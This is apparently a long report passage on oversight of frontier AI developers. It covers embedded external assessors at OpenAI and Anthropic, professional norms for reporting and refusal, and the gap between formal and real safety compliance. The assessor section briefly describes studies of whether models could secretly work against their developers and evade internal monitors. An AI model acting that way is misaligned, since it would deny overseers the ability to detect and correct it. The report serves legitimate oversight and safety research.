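The reviewers described so far are all company employees, except for the outside experts in Anthropic's policy and the non-executive members of a board. Embedded assessors work for other organisations but have continuing access to a developer's internal models, records or staff. Until recently, outside testers usually saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do serious harm while only employees are using it. A tester who sees only the model also cannot tell whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

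For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited step-by-step reasoning, and extensive private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of when models are released. The companies approved which private information METR could disclose.

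In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month OpenAI published what it wanted from such work, including time to fix problems before anyone published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company linked the work to its commitments under a White House accord on AI.

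| Assessor | What it will examine | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, records of flagged behaviour and approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that existing tests missed | Versions of the model from that run, records of what it did and records from the monitors |
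| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good and cover enough | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that researchers can fix faults | Internal models and systems, on terms that are mostly unpublished |

METR may get a second assignment, on monitoring, if the two sides can agree on its scope. Goodfire, by contrast, works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the help but does not consider it oversight.

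Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the clearest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides on each request for more access, and can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders otherwise know least about. Transluce controls the rest of the report, takes no payment, and can disclose what it asked for and did not get. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full text. This may be the most valuable term, because it gives the committee an account of the company's safety work that did not come through the chief executive.

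Apollo Research has secured similar rights to describe the limits it works under, and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents these rights as an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable.

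Critics replied within days that this was far less access than an employee has, and Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff can talk to people whom OpenAI has approved in advance, but if anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation gets far. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company under investigation should not have the final say on so much of what the investigators see. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows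 its own safety practices and commitments. Schuett intended that job for an internal auditor, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have it at the moment.

OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and they can use a procedure for getting a statement from the company about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

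Some limits on which files assessors can read are easy to defend, because an outsider who could read every file would be a security risk, and few employees have that access either. METR's own standard, from October, was only access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. But the list of approved staff is hard to justify on these grounds, because it keeps assessors away from the people most likely to tell them they are examining the wrong things. An engineer who knows that a monitor has been failing for weeks may not be on the list, and the assessors would not know to ask for her.

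Time also limits what assessors can learn. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Apollo's four months should let its staff read more of the evidence themselves. Transluce's six weeks may not be enough to read much of what it describes as a large number of transcripts.

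In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a paper on frontier AI auditing that set out what outside auditors would need, including access to the inside of the models, the training process, how the company divides its computing power, records of how it makes decisions, and interviews with staff. They also grade audits by how much confidence the results deserve. At the lowest level auditors examine particular systems within a fixed period, and at the highest they verify continuously and could catch a company that was trying to deceive them. OpenAI's pilots cover part of the first two items and a little of the last. They leave out the decision records, and without those an assessor can establish that a test was poor but not whether anyone relied on it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results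 affect decisions to release a model.

Anthropic's equivalent is harder to judge because there is much less public detail about the terms on which evaluators will work inside the company. Anthropic made its pledge first, and the pledge was strong. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic in September, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for such work. OpenAI's critics could object to the approved staff list because the assessors had published it. To assess Anthropic's arrangement, critics would first need to know who chooses the evaluators, who can stop them from publishing, and whether employees need permission to speak to them.

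## Professional norms for reporting, dissent and refusal

Even if every employee were free to talk to assessors, an engineer who knows that a monitor has been failing would still have to decide to speak up. Her company's rules may require her to, and she may believe that she should. A professional norm would give her another reason. Members of an occupation expect each other to follow such norms, whatever their employers' rules say.

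A professional norm of reporting differs from a company rule, a personal conviction and a safety culture. If a manager scraps the reporting rule, the company can no longer discipline an engineer for keeping quiet, but under a professional norm engineers elsewhere would still think badly of her. If she reports out of personal conviction and then resigns, her replacement may not share it. Safety culture affects how her colleagues react to the report, but it belongs to the organisation. A professional norm still applies when she changes jobs, and her new colleagues will already expect her to follow it.

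### What holds a norm in place

Established professions can punish members who break their norms. An American civil engineer who takes responsibility for a public bridge must hold a state licence and seal the drawings. If she seals a design she knows to be unsafe, a state board can revoke her licence and end her career. The profession's code of ethics puts public safety above an employer's wishes, so when she refuses to seal something, her manager can't easily dismiss it as a personal quarrel. Doctors also learn, through years of supervised hospital work, which mistakes their colleagues will forgive.

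AI safety staff have few professional supports for reporting, dissent or refusal. They need no licence to approve a frontier model. Computing societies publish codes of ethics, but an engineer can spend a whole career at an AI developer without joining one. Kroll and colleagues point out that nobody speaks of "responsible civil engineering" or "trustworthy medicine", because those fields have institutions and habits that make safety measures normal and enforceable. Licences are not essential, since many aerospace engineers never hold one, but breaking professional norms has to have consequences. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to report faults, because they are at risk themselves.

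AI safety staff have professional standing to lose, and the best of them can easily find another job. Kroll and colleagues note that leading experts move between companies partly based on how seriously they think each one takes safety. This gives experts some power over employers who need them, but mostly if they are well known. Someone who leaves, as David Robinson left OpenAI, also no longer has a say in the next launch.

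### Habits from machine-learning research

Many AI safety staff share a background in machine-learning research, which teaches them to value different things than safety engineering does. If a model passes 999 of 1,000 tests, a researcher reports a score of 99.9%, while a safety engineer asks what happened in the test it failed.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes two differences between mainstream and safety research. Mainstream researchers try to show what a system can do, whereas safety researchers have to show what nobody can make it do. Safety researchers also need to limit the worst outcome, while mainstream researchers report average performance. A study can get one of these right and the other wrong, for instance by attacking a model hard and then reporting only the average result of the attacks.

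Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie borrows the principle behind that target, that people should demand stronger evidence when a failure would be worse. He doesn't propose a similar figure for AI, because nobody has the accident records or the list of possible failures needed to calculate one.

Navaie checked ten alignment research papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, all from specialities where the aim is to attack models. Nine discussed their limitations properly, so researchers are quite willing to admit doubts about their own work, but they are much less used to outsiders trying to prove them wrong. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, and with so few papers the true share with independent checks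 could be as high as 28%.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers against a code of conduct he proposes. He concludes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but his own averages give partial credit to three of the four groups. The code would require at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. Nobody has tested whether the code improves research, and Navaie accepts that a company adopting it alone would take on burdens that its rivals avoid. He suggests that conferences make such checks a condition of publication and that funders spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute important claims. These measures could change what researchers publish, but many of a developer's most important safety judgements never become papers.

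### Bad news and near misses

People are expected to report a hazard before it hurts anyone, even if they caused it. In American aviation, a pilot who breaks a rule by accident can report it to NASA within ten days. NASA removes the names and shares the lesson, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. Kroll and colleagues recommend such arrangements because they make reporting safe for the individual and give the organisation a reason to act. The colleague who opened an outside connection in the practice network's configuration file knows more about that mistake than anyone else. If the company punishes her for admitting it, her colleagues will probably not report their own mistakes.

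People can report bad news properly and still achieve nothing. Kroll and colleagues describe how a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank was vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank was growing and did not want that result, so the department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and its depositors withdrew their money so fast that it collapsed.

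A hazard may also go unreported because people have stopped seeing it as one. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009) cites Thomas Beamish's study of an oil field in the Guadalupe Dunes in California, where pipes leaked for 38 years. The leak was so slow and constant that it seemed routine, and the agencies that handled pollution were set up to deal with sudden spills. Engineers could easily come to see an AI monitor's false alerts as routine if it raises forty a day. An engineer who would report a single strange alert may not think the forty are worth reporting.

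### How exceptions became the standard at NASA

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where the cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. After NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers discussed it privately and withdrew the advice.

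The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and attributed the launch to the "normalization of deviance" rather than to managers knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. She used the term for a process in which people gradually accept a departure from a standard as normal because nothing bad follows.

The shuttle's designers had assumed that hot gas would not damage the O-rings. In 1981 the second flight came back with an eroded ring. Engineers measured the damage, calculated that the ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with erosion within the range they had already accepted, it no longer seemed like a warning. Then gas got past a ring altogether, and they relied on the second ring behind it. Each decision was supported by calculations and a successful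 flight, but within five years the standard had gone from no erosion to as much erosion as the latest analysis allowed.

This history made it much harder to object on the evening before the launch. Thiokol's engineers had helped to approve the earlier flights, so NASA could reasonably ask what had changed. The engineers suspected the cold, because the worst leak had occurred on the coldest flight, but there had also been a leak on a warm day. Contractors usually had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe, which they couldn't do.

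Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to dissent is not enough, since the engineers did dissent. The engineers also needed protected channels, standing and the power to affect the decision. Telling staff to be more vigilant would not have solved the problem either. As Silbey explains, Vaughan traces the failure to the ordinary habit of treating new events as examples of familiar ones, which no organisation could function without. But an organisation can counter this habit, since Vaughan found that air traffic controllers openly discuss even the smallest mishaps, which NASA did not do. An AI developer could require staff to write down, when they first accept an exception, what would make them withdraw it. For example, a team that lets a run continue with one monitor broken would have to decide then how many days the run can continue without it.

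### Sincere and assigned critics

Organisations often try to guarantee dissent by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group. But experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues suggest that an assigned critic works less well than one who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant considered a legal case and learned that two others agreed with her in favouring low compensation. In some groups, a further person argued for high compensation, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers wrote his arguments in advance and kept them identical in both cases. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted the total and how many were the participants'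 own.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of more reasons for what they already believed. This might have been because participants did not know the advocate's real opinion, so the researchers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the position he had to argue, one known to disagree with it, and one whose view nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three on the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with, even better than the advocate known to believe the arguments he had been assigned.

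*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about this research, offers the explanation that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. It also says that a dissenter can help even when she is wrong, because she breaks the group's unanimity and others feel freer to disagree. A company that tracks whose objections turned out to be right might therefore discourage some useful ones.

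These experiments measured ideas in a laboratory, where no one had to decide whether to delay a launch, and they do not show that assigned critics are useless. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions, though more slowly, than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two opposing plans. Neither method involved sincere dissent, so the study does not contradict Nemeth's results, but it suggests that some kinds of formal criticism are better than others.

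OpenAI's training guidelines, which require a team member to write a dissent before a run, could produce a critic with real doubts or one who is only playing the role. If the team leader picks whoever is free, he will probably get role-play. He could instead ask who has doubts about the run and give one of them the job. If nobody does, the critic should spend less time writing arguments and more time running tests, because a connection test that reaches the internet is just as alarming whether or not the tester expected it to. Kroll and colleagues also recommend premortems, in which everyone imagines that the project has already failed and suggests why. This gives people an excuse to mention real doubts.

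### Refusing to proceed

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch *Challenger*. His company needed a signature, so a vice-president in Utah signed instead and faxed it. McDonald's refusal only moved the decision to someone else. Refusal works as a norm when the next person asked to sign also refuses, or at least asks why the first person did.

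A company can make refusal easier by deciding in advance which refusals it will accept. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a junior pilot who overrides a senior one. This works only if the airline has already decided that it would rather lose some money than risk a crash. If managers reopen that question each time, the junior pilot has to win the argument while the plane may be in danger.

Large technology companies already have a rule like this for keeping their websites running. In site reliability engineering, a discipline that Google developed, a team agrees beforehand how much failure it will tolerate, called an error budget. If a service has to be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 130 minutes in a 90-day quarter. Once the team has used those minutes, it stops launching new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule this, but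 doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. Google's textbook says the budget takes the politics out of such decisions. Kroll and colleagues think it only moves the politics to an earlier stage, when people set the budget. Even so, an engineer who blocks a launch can point to a number her managers agreed to when they were under less pressure.

An AI developer could apply the same rule to near misses and stop new runs after, say, two isolation failures in a quarter, but it could not sensibly budget for catastrophes. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. A company loses money when its website goes down, so reliability is in its interest, but many of the harms of an unsafe model may fall on people outside the company. They expect safety to need outside pressure, such as regulation, where it conflicts with a company's interests.

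Employees of rival companies have tried to make refusal collective. In February 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they urged their own leaders to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that the government's pressure worked only if "none of us know where the others stand". That describes McDonald's problem quite well, since someone who refuses alone doesn't know whether the next person will sign. But the signatories asked their companies to refuse and did not promise to refuse the work themselves if the companies gave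 in.

### Whether a company can build these habits on purpose

Kroll and colleagues doubt that a company can acquire such habits simply by adding procedures. They argue that people often knew about the danger before a disaster and failed to act on it. They describe six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters and how each applies to AI.

| Lesson | A past case | The same problem in AI |
|---|---|---|
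| Organisations underestimate risk | Operators and regulators discounted injuries from the Therac-25 radiation machine because they trusted its design | Staff treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety |
| Incentives work against safety | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers lack a veto |
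| Constant rushing uses up safety margins | At Chernobyl, a safety test slipped into the night so that nearby factories could meet their quotas | Executives talk of a race, and customers come to depend on unfinished products |
| Nobody wants bad news | Facebook's researchers found that Instagram affected teenage girls' mental health, and a former employee testified that the company ignored them | Lawyers and publicists handle findings about harm |
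| Safe components do not make a safe system | A badly formatted update to a security program stopped computers around the world | Developers rely on filters instead of examining the whole system |
| Designers pass responsibility to users and operators | An Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, and prosecutors charged the safety driver | The "human in the loop" takes the blame for errors she had little chance of catching |

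The disasters are better documented than the claims about AI, and not all of those claims fit every developer. For example, OpenAI's guidelines now let three senior people veto a training run. But the lessons help explain why the norms fail. An engineer may believe in reporting near misses and still not report one when she has two launches that week and her bonus depends on both.

Kroll and colleagues recommend remedies such as critics with real influence, records that let people trace a decision, teams with varied backgrounds and rehearsals for failure. They warn against treating these as parts a company can simply add. Following Silbey, they complain that engineers tend to think of culture as something to install, like an operating system. In their view, culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but people still have to take those actions.

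Silbey objects to talk of safety culture partly because she thinks it often shifts responsibility to the workers with the least authority. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Falling rates of personal injuries had reassured the company beforehand. BP named worker fatigue as one of the causes, but an independent panel traced the fatigue to management, which had relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people, so a campaign to make workers more alert would have left the overtime in place.

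Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, are more hopeful. These organisations do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, and the researchers claim that others can deliberately adopt the habits behind this record. People in these organisations look constantly for signs of failure and distrust simple explanations. They pay close attention to the front line, prepare to recover from surprises, and pass decisions to whoever is best placed to make them. They also train hard, rehearse emergencies and build in backups.

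The best evidence against this optimism comes from Scott Sagan's 1993 study of American nuclear weapons, which Silbey discusses. In formerly secret records, Sagan found repeated near misses, broken safety procedures and officers who had not learned from earlier incidents, although the system had looked reliable because there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. Rival groups within the military hid embarrassing information from each other. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule air base in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four went off. The bomber was in the air as a backup in case an attack destroyed other weapons, so a measure meant to add reliability had created the danger.

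Silbey also complains that the theory changes to fit the evidence. For example, early versions excluded learning by trial and error, while later ones praised it. Some organisations with all the recommended habits have still had accidents, and supporters have tended to respond by blaming poor management or redefining success. These are serious problems for anyone who promises a developer that the habits will keep it safe.

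The hopeful researchers seem right that people can deliberately learn some of these habits. The veterans' hospitals taught surgical teams to hold briefings, and even Kroll and colleagues accept that team training can improve safety when it helps people overcome differences in rank. But the hospitals also set aside time for the briefings and kept checking on the teams. A developer that wants engineers to report near misses should probably start with practical changes like these, and with how it treats the first engineer who delays a launch. Silbey thinks a single harmonious culture is the wrong goal, and would add that disagreement between groups can be useful if each has enough power to check the others, as in the submarine programme.

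### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face incident, employees of competing AI developers published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it became necessary. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the full text, which warns that AI research may soon be automated and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. The signatories added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

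The letter could be the beginning of a profession. Members of a profession have to recognise each other as colleagues even when their employers compete, and in this letter more than a thousand people publicly agreed on a danger in their own work. Many of them were influential, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the heads of safety or alignment at several companies, and Amodei. Mowshowitz considers the letter strong evidence that many employees expect research to accelerate soon and are frightened of what might follow.

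The list of names weakens this interpretation. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy made on the day of publication, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer as well as safety researchers, so they belong to an industry's workforce rather than to one occupation with shared standards of work. Another difficulty is that 267 signed anonymously. They may have had good reasons, but colleagues can't hold anonymous signatories accountable. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

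Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, which probably made it more persuasive in Washington but also meant that most signatories took little risk with their employers. A professional norm matters most when an employer wants the opposite, and signing this statement did not test that. The signatories asked the government to act but committed to nothing in their own jobs, so an engineer who signed could still approve a doubtful run.

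The wording also let people with different views sign. Mowshowitz praises the drafters for asking only for preparation, which let people who opposed slowing down now support the option of doing so later. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought they had softened the message too much. He said that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. But the letter's signatories have hardly any of the support that bridge engineers get from licences, a code and a public that expects them to speak up.

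The letter is therefore better evidence that the signatories share a fear than that they share a standard. It may still help a standard form, because the signatories now know roughly how many people at rival companies agree with them. Stronger evidence of a shared standard would be an engineer refusing to start a run, and a replacement from a rival company asking why and then refusing too.

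## Formal compliance and real orientation

Formal compliance means having things like a safety committee, a framework and a procedure for raising concerns, whether or not they alter decisions. A company has a real orientation towards safety if safety findings change its decisions even when it loses money, time or position as a result. A company can have either without the other. For example, a start-up may have no committee but a founder who cancels a launch over one worrying test result. People outside a company can find out that it has a committee, but they would probably never hear about it if an engineer and her replacement both refused to start a run.

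Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice, or between its practice and the result it wants. Engineers who skip the connection test on the practice network create the first kind of gap. If they always run the test but it misses a route through DNS, they create the second, which is harder to find because the records are in order. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cites the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who think this second kind of gap has become more common as the public demands more transparency, because a company that ignores its own policy now looks immoral. They expect it especially where results are hard to measure, as they are in most AI safety work.

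### Structure as ceremony

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt departments, rules and job titles because society regards them as proper, and that doing so brings trust, money and a better chance of survival. Sociologists had assumed that these structures exist to coordinate work, but researchers who observed organisations kept finding that people broke the rules and that many decisions had no effect. No Smoking signs protect an organisation from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them, and a safety department can do the same. Economic forecasts that nobody reads or believes can still reassure investors and, if a plan fails, show that the managers were careful.

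Some of these structures get in the way of the work. An organisation that refused to adopt them would lose support, and one that adopted them while admitting they don't suit its work would look worse. Meyer and Rowan think many organisations instead keep the structure and let people work much as before. Managers leave the details to professionals, describe goals vaguely and avoid collecting figures that would reveal whether anything works. Inspections become ceremonial, since a thorough one would expose the gap between the structure and the work. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with this by accepting credentials at face value.

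This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent", because people who trust their colleagues often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. A safety officer whose post is mostly for show may be sincere, and so may the chief executive who appointed her. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether such organisations are less effective overall.

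Inspectors who want to look past the ceremony can rarely judge the work itself. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing in Britain and North America grew rapidly from the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. An auditor can rarely judge whether a surgeon operates well, so she checks the hospital's system for controlling its surgeons, and the hospital learns to produce records she can check. *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, a summary of Power's research for Britain's national assessment of university research, the REF, reports that many practitioners call the result "box-ticking". It adds that risks which were easy to audit received more attention than complex ones, a weakness that became more apparent in the 2008 financial crisis. Power's *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit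 society* (2019) nevertheless concludes that auditing is not inherently harmful to an organisation's values and may support them.

Put together, the sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. A company needs the approval of regulators, investors, customers and recruits as well as products that work.
2. These outsiders cannot easily see whether its safety work prevents harm, so they look for posts, documents and procedures that they recognise.
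3. If those posts and procedures controlled decisions, they would slow the company down.
4. The cheapest way to win approval is therefore to have them and keep them away from decisions.
5. Inspectors cannot easily see results either, so they mostly check the same documents.

If these premises are right, safety structures will spread whether or not they work, and finding one at a company is weak evidence of how it makes decisions. The structures may still have an effect, since a company may adopt a committee for show and later find it useful.

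The second premise applies more to some kinds of work than to others. Meyer and Rowan contrast car makers with schools, because customers and governments can inspect each car but would find it much harder to discredit a graduate. A frontier developer resembles both. Its customers find out within an hour if a coding assistant writes bad code, but they can't tell whether the last training run came close to disaster. Decoupling is therefore more likely in its safety work than in its product work. The third premise also has exceptions, because an agent that deletes a customer's archive hurts the business too. A company has more reason to keep safety staff at a distance when the harm is rare, severe and likely to fall on strangers.

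### Judges who trusted the grievance procedure

The best evidence that authorities can mistake formal structures for real compliance comes from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not specify what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by writing anti-harassment policies and setting up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied these measures for decades and saw much of them as symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the structures the law seems to require without materially changing what it does.

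In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of a grievance procedure or similar structure that an employer had not discriminated. In effect, the courts adopted employers' own idea of what compliance looked like. Judges did this most often when the person suing had little power, and when the case required them to assess something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Edelman and two colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures uncritically.

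These studies show how judges reasoned, but not whether any particular grievance procedure worked. Most disputes never reach a written opinion, and some of the employers who won may have treated people fairly. The worry is that a judge who did not examine how the procedure worked could not have known whether they had. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book *Working Law*, leaves open when symbolic structures might be effective.

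*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, followed 708 American workplaces over about three decades and compared how the share of women and Black people in management changed after different diversity measures. Training managers and grading them on diversity had the least effect. The broadest gains came after employers made somebody responsible, through an affirmative action plan, a committee or dedicated staff, and other measures worked better at those workplaces. Employers chose their own measures, so the more committed ones may have been more likely to appoint someone. Even so, the study provides evidence about results, which most of the debate lacks, and suggests that a new post can have more than a symbolic effect.

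### The dispute over privacy officers

Corporate privacy staff are a closer parallel to AI safety staff, and two groups of researchers came to nearly opposite conclusions about them. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom people in the field regarded as leaders. Many companies had created the post to deal with regulators. The officers described a more ambitious job, advising on strategy and asking what customers would expect a company to do with their data, not only whether they had ticked a consent form.

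Bamberger and Mulligan thought that vague law had helped. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices, and companies couldn't be sure in advance what that covered, so executives needed someone who could predict what the agency and the public would object to. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) summarises the argument that ambiguity made companies rely on the judgement of their privacy staff, which gave those staff autonomy and power. Bamberger and Mulligan recommended building on this by getting privacy onto the board's agenda, appointing a professional who works across departments, and placing people with expertise inside each business unit.

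For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the legal scholar Ari Waldman then spoke to people below the privacy chiefs, studying the engineers and other technologists who build products and the lawyers who write privacy notices. He found that the chiefs' ideas had hardly reached them. Engineers tended to think of privacy narrowly, often as data security, and it barely figured in design. In later work he argued that companies limit privacy staff's contact with product teams and give them documents and procedures to manage instead. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) quotes his conclusion that these workers are "so constrained by antiprivacy organizational structures" that they end up serving corporate surveillance.

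Both accounts could be accurate. Bamberger and Mulligan asked respected officers about their own influence, and Waldman asked the people that influence should have reached. A privacy officer can influence the chief executive without changing what engineers build. Engineers are better placed to say whether the post changes products, although they would not know about a product that the privacy officer had stopped before it reached them. Neither side measured whether customers' data was safer.

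Edelman argues that vague laws weakened civil rights, while Bamberger and Mulligan argue that they strengthened privacy officers. One plausible explanation for the difference is that privacy failures became visible and civil rights failures did not. Someone who is turned down for a job rarely learns the real reason. But by the mid-2000s many American states required companies to notify customers whose data had leaked, so a failure could become a news story. Executives who fear a visible failure need someone who can prevent it, but if failures stay hidden, they only need someone who can document an effort. If this is right, rules that make incidents public will give a safety officer at an AI developer more power than rules that require the company to have one.

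### What ethics staff told interviewers

If a company hires a sincere person for a post that exists only for show, that person will try to make the post matter. Several researchers have interviewed such people at technology companies, mostly responsible AI staff.

The first studies found that practitioners had little support. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 of them, who most often described a lack of accountability, badly informed trade-offs against performance, and misaligned incentives. Their companies usually acted only under outside pressure. Participants at a workshop on the early findings recommended giving people at several levels the power to veto, which few of them seem to have had.

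Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for their study and managed 25 interviews, because many declined over confidentiality agreements or on legal advice. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning outside responsible AI. The ethics staff said that colleagues were usually friendly. They still had trouble getting recommendations adopted, for three reasons:

- Launches came first. A former engineer said that no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of someone's product launch.
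- Managers rewarded what they could measure. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to prove that a harm would cost more than the engagement it brought in, and never saw anyone manage it.
- Companies kept reorganising. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Staff who relied on personal relationships to get anything done had to build them again each time.

One interview, with a director working outside responsible AI at a large technology company, illustrates decoupling well. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and the company was well managed, so problems rarely surfaced. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

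People without formal authority took a personal risk when they raised a concern. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one who found a problem just before a launch, and nothing would have protected him when he reported it. Others avoided the risk by changing their vocabulary. One woman almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and told them she was there to help them make a better product.

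Ahlawat and colleagues found that this tactic had become common. They interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics in industry or had done so in the previous three years. These staff had been quite successful at creating standard release procedures, documents and reusable tools, but the procedures often failed to change what a product did. Staff got furthest when they could present a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality, but concerns that were neither tended to drop out, leaving what the researchers call "minimum viable ethics". The same could easily happen to work on severe risks, because a model that would help a terrorist make a weapon may still be an excellent product for ordinary customers.

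The most recent overview, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging about structure than about results. It reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025.

| | What has improved | What has not |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Staff outside ethics roles now usually recognise the issues | More than 120 of the studies found that even people assigned to the work often lacked the knowledge or training for it |
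| Roles | Advocates working on their own initiative have given way to specialists with defined jobs | Teams remain short of people, and burnout is common |
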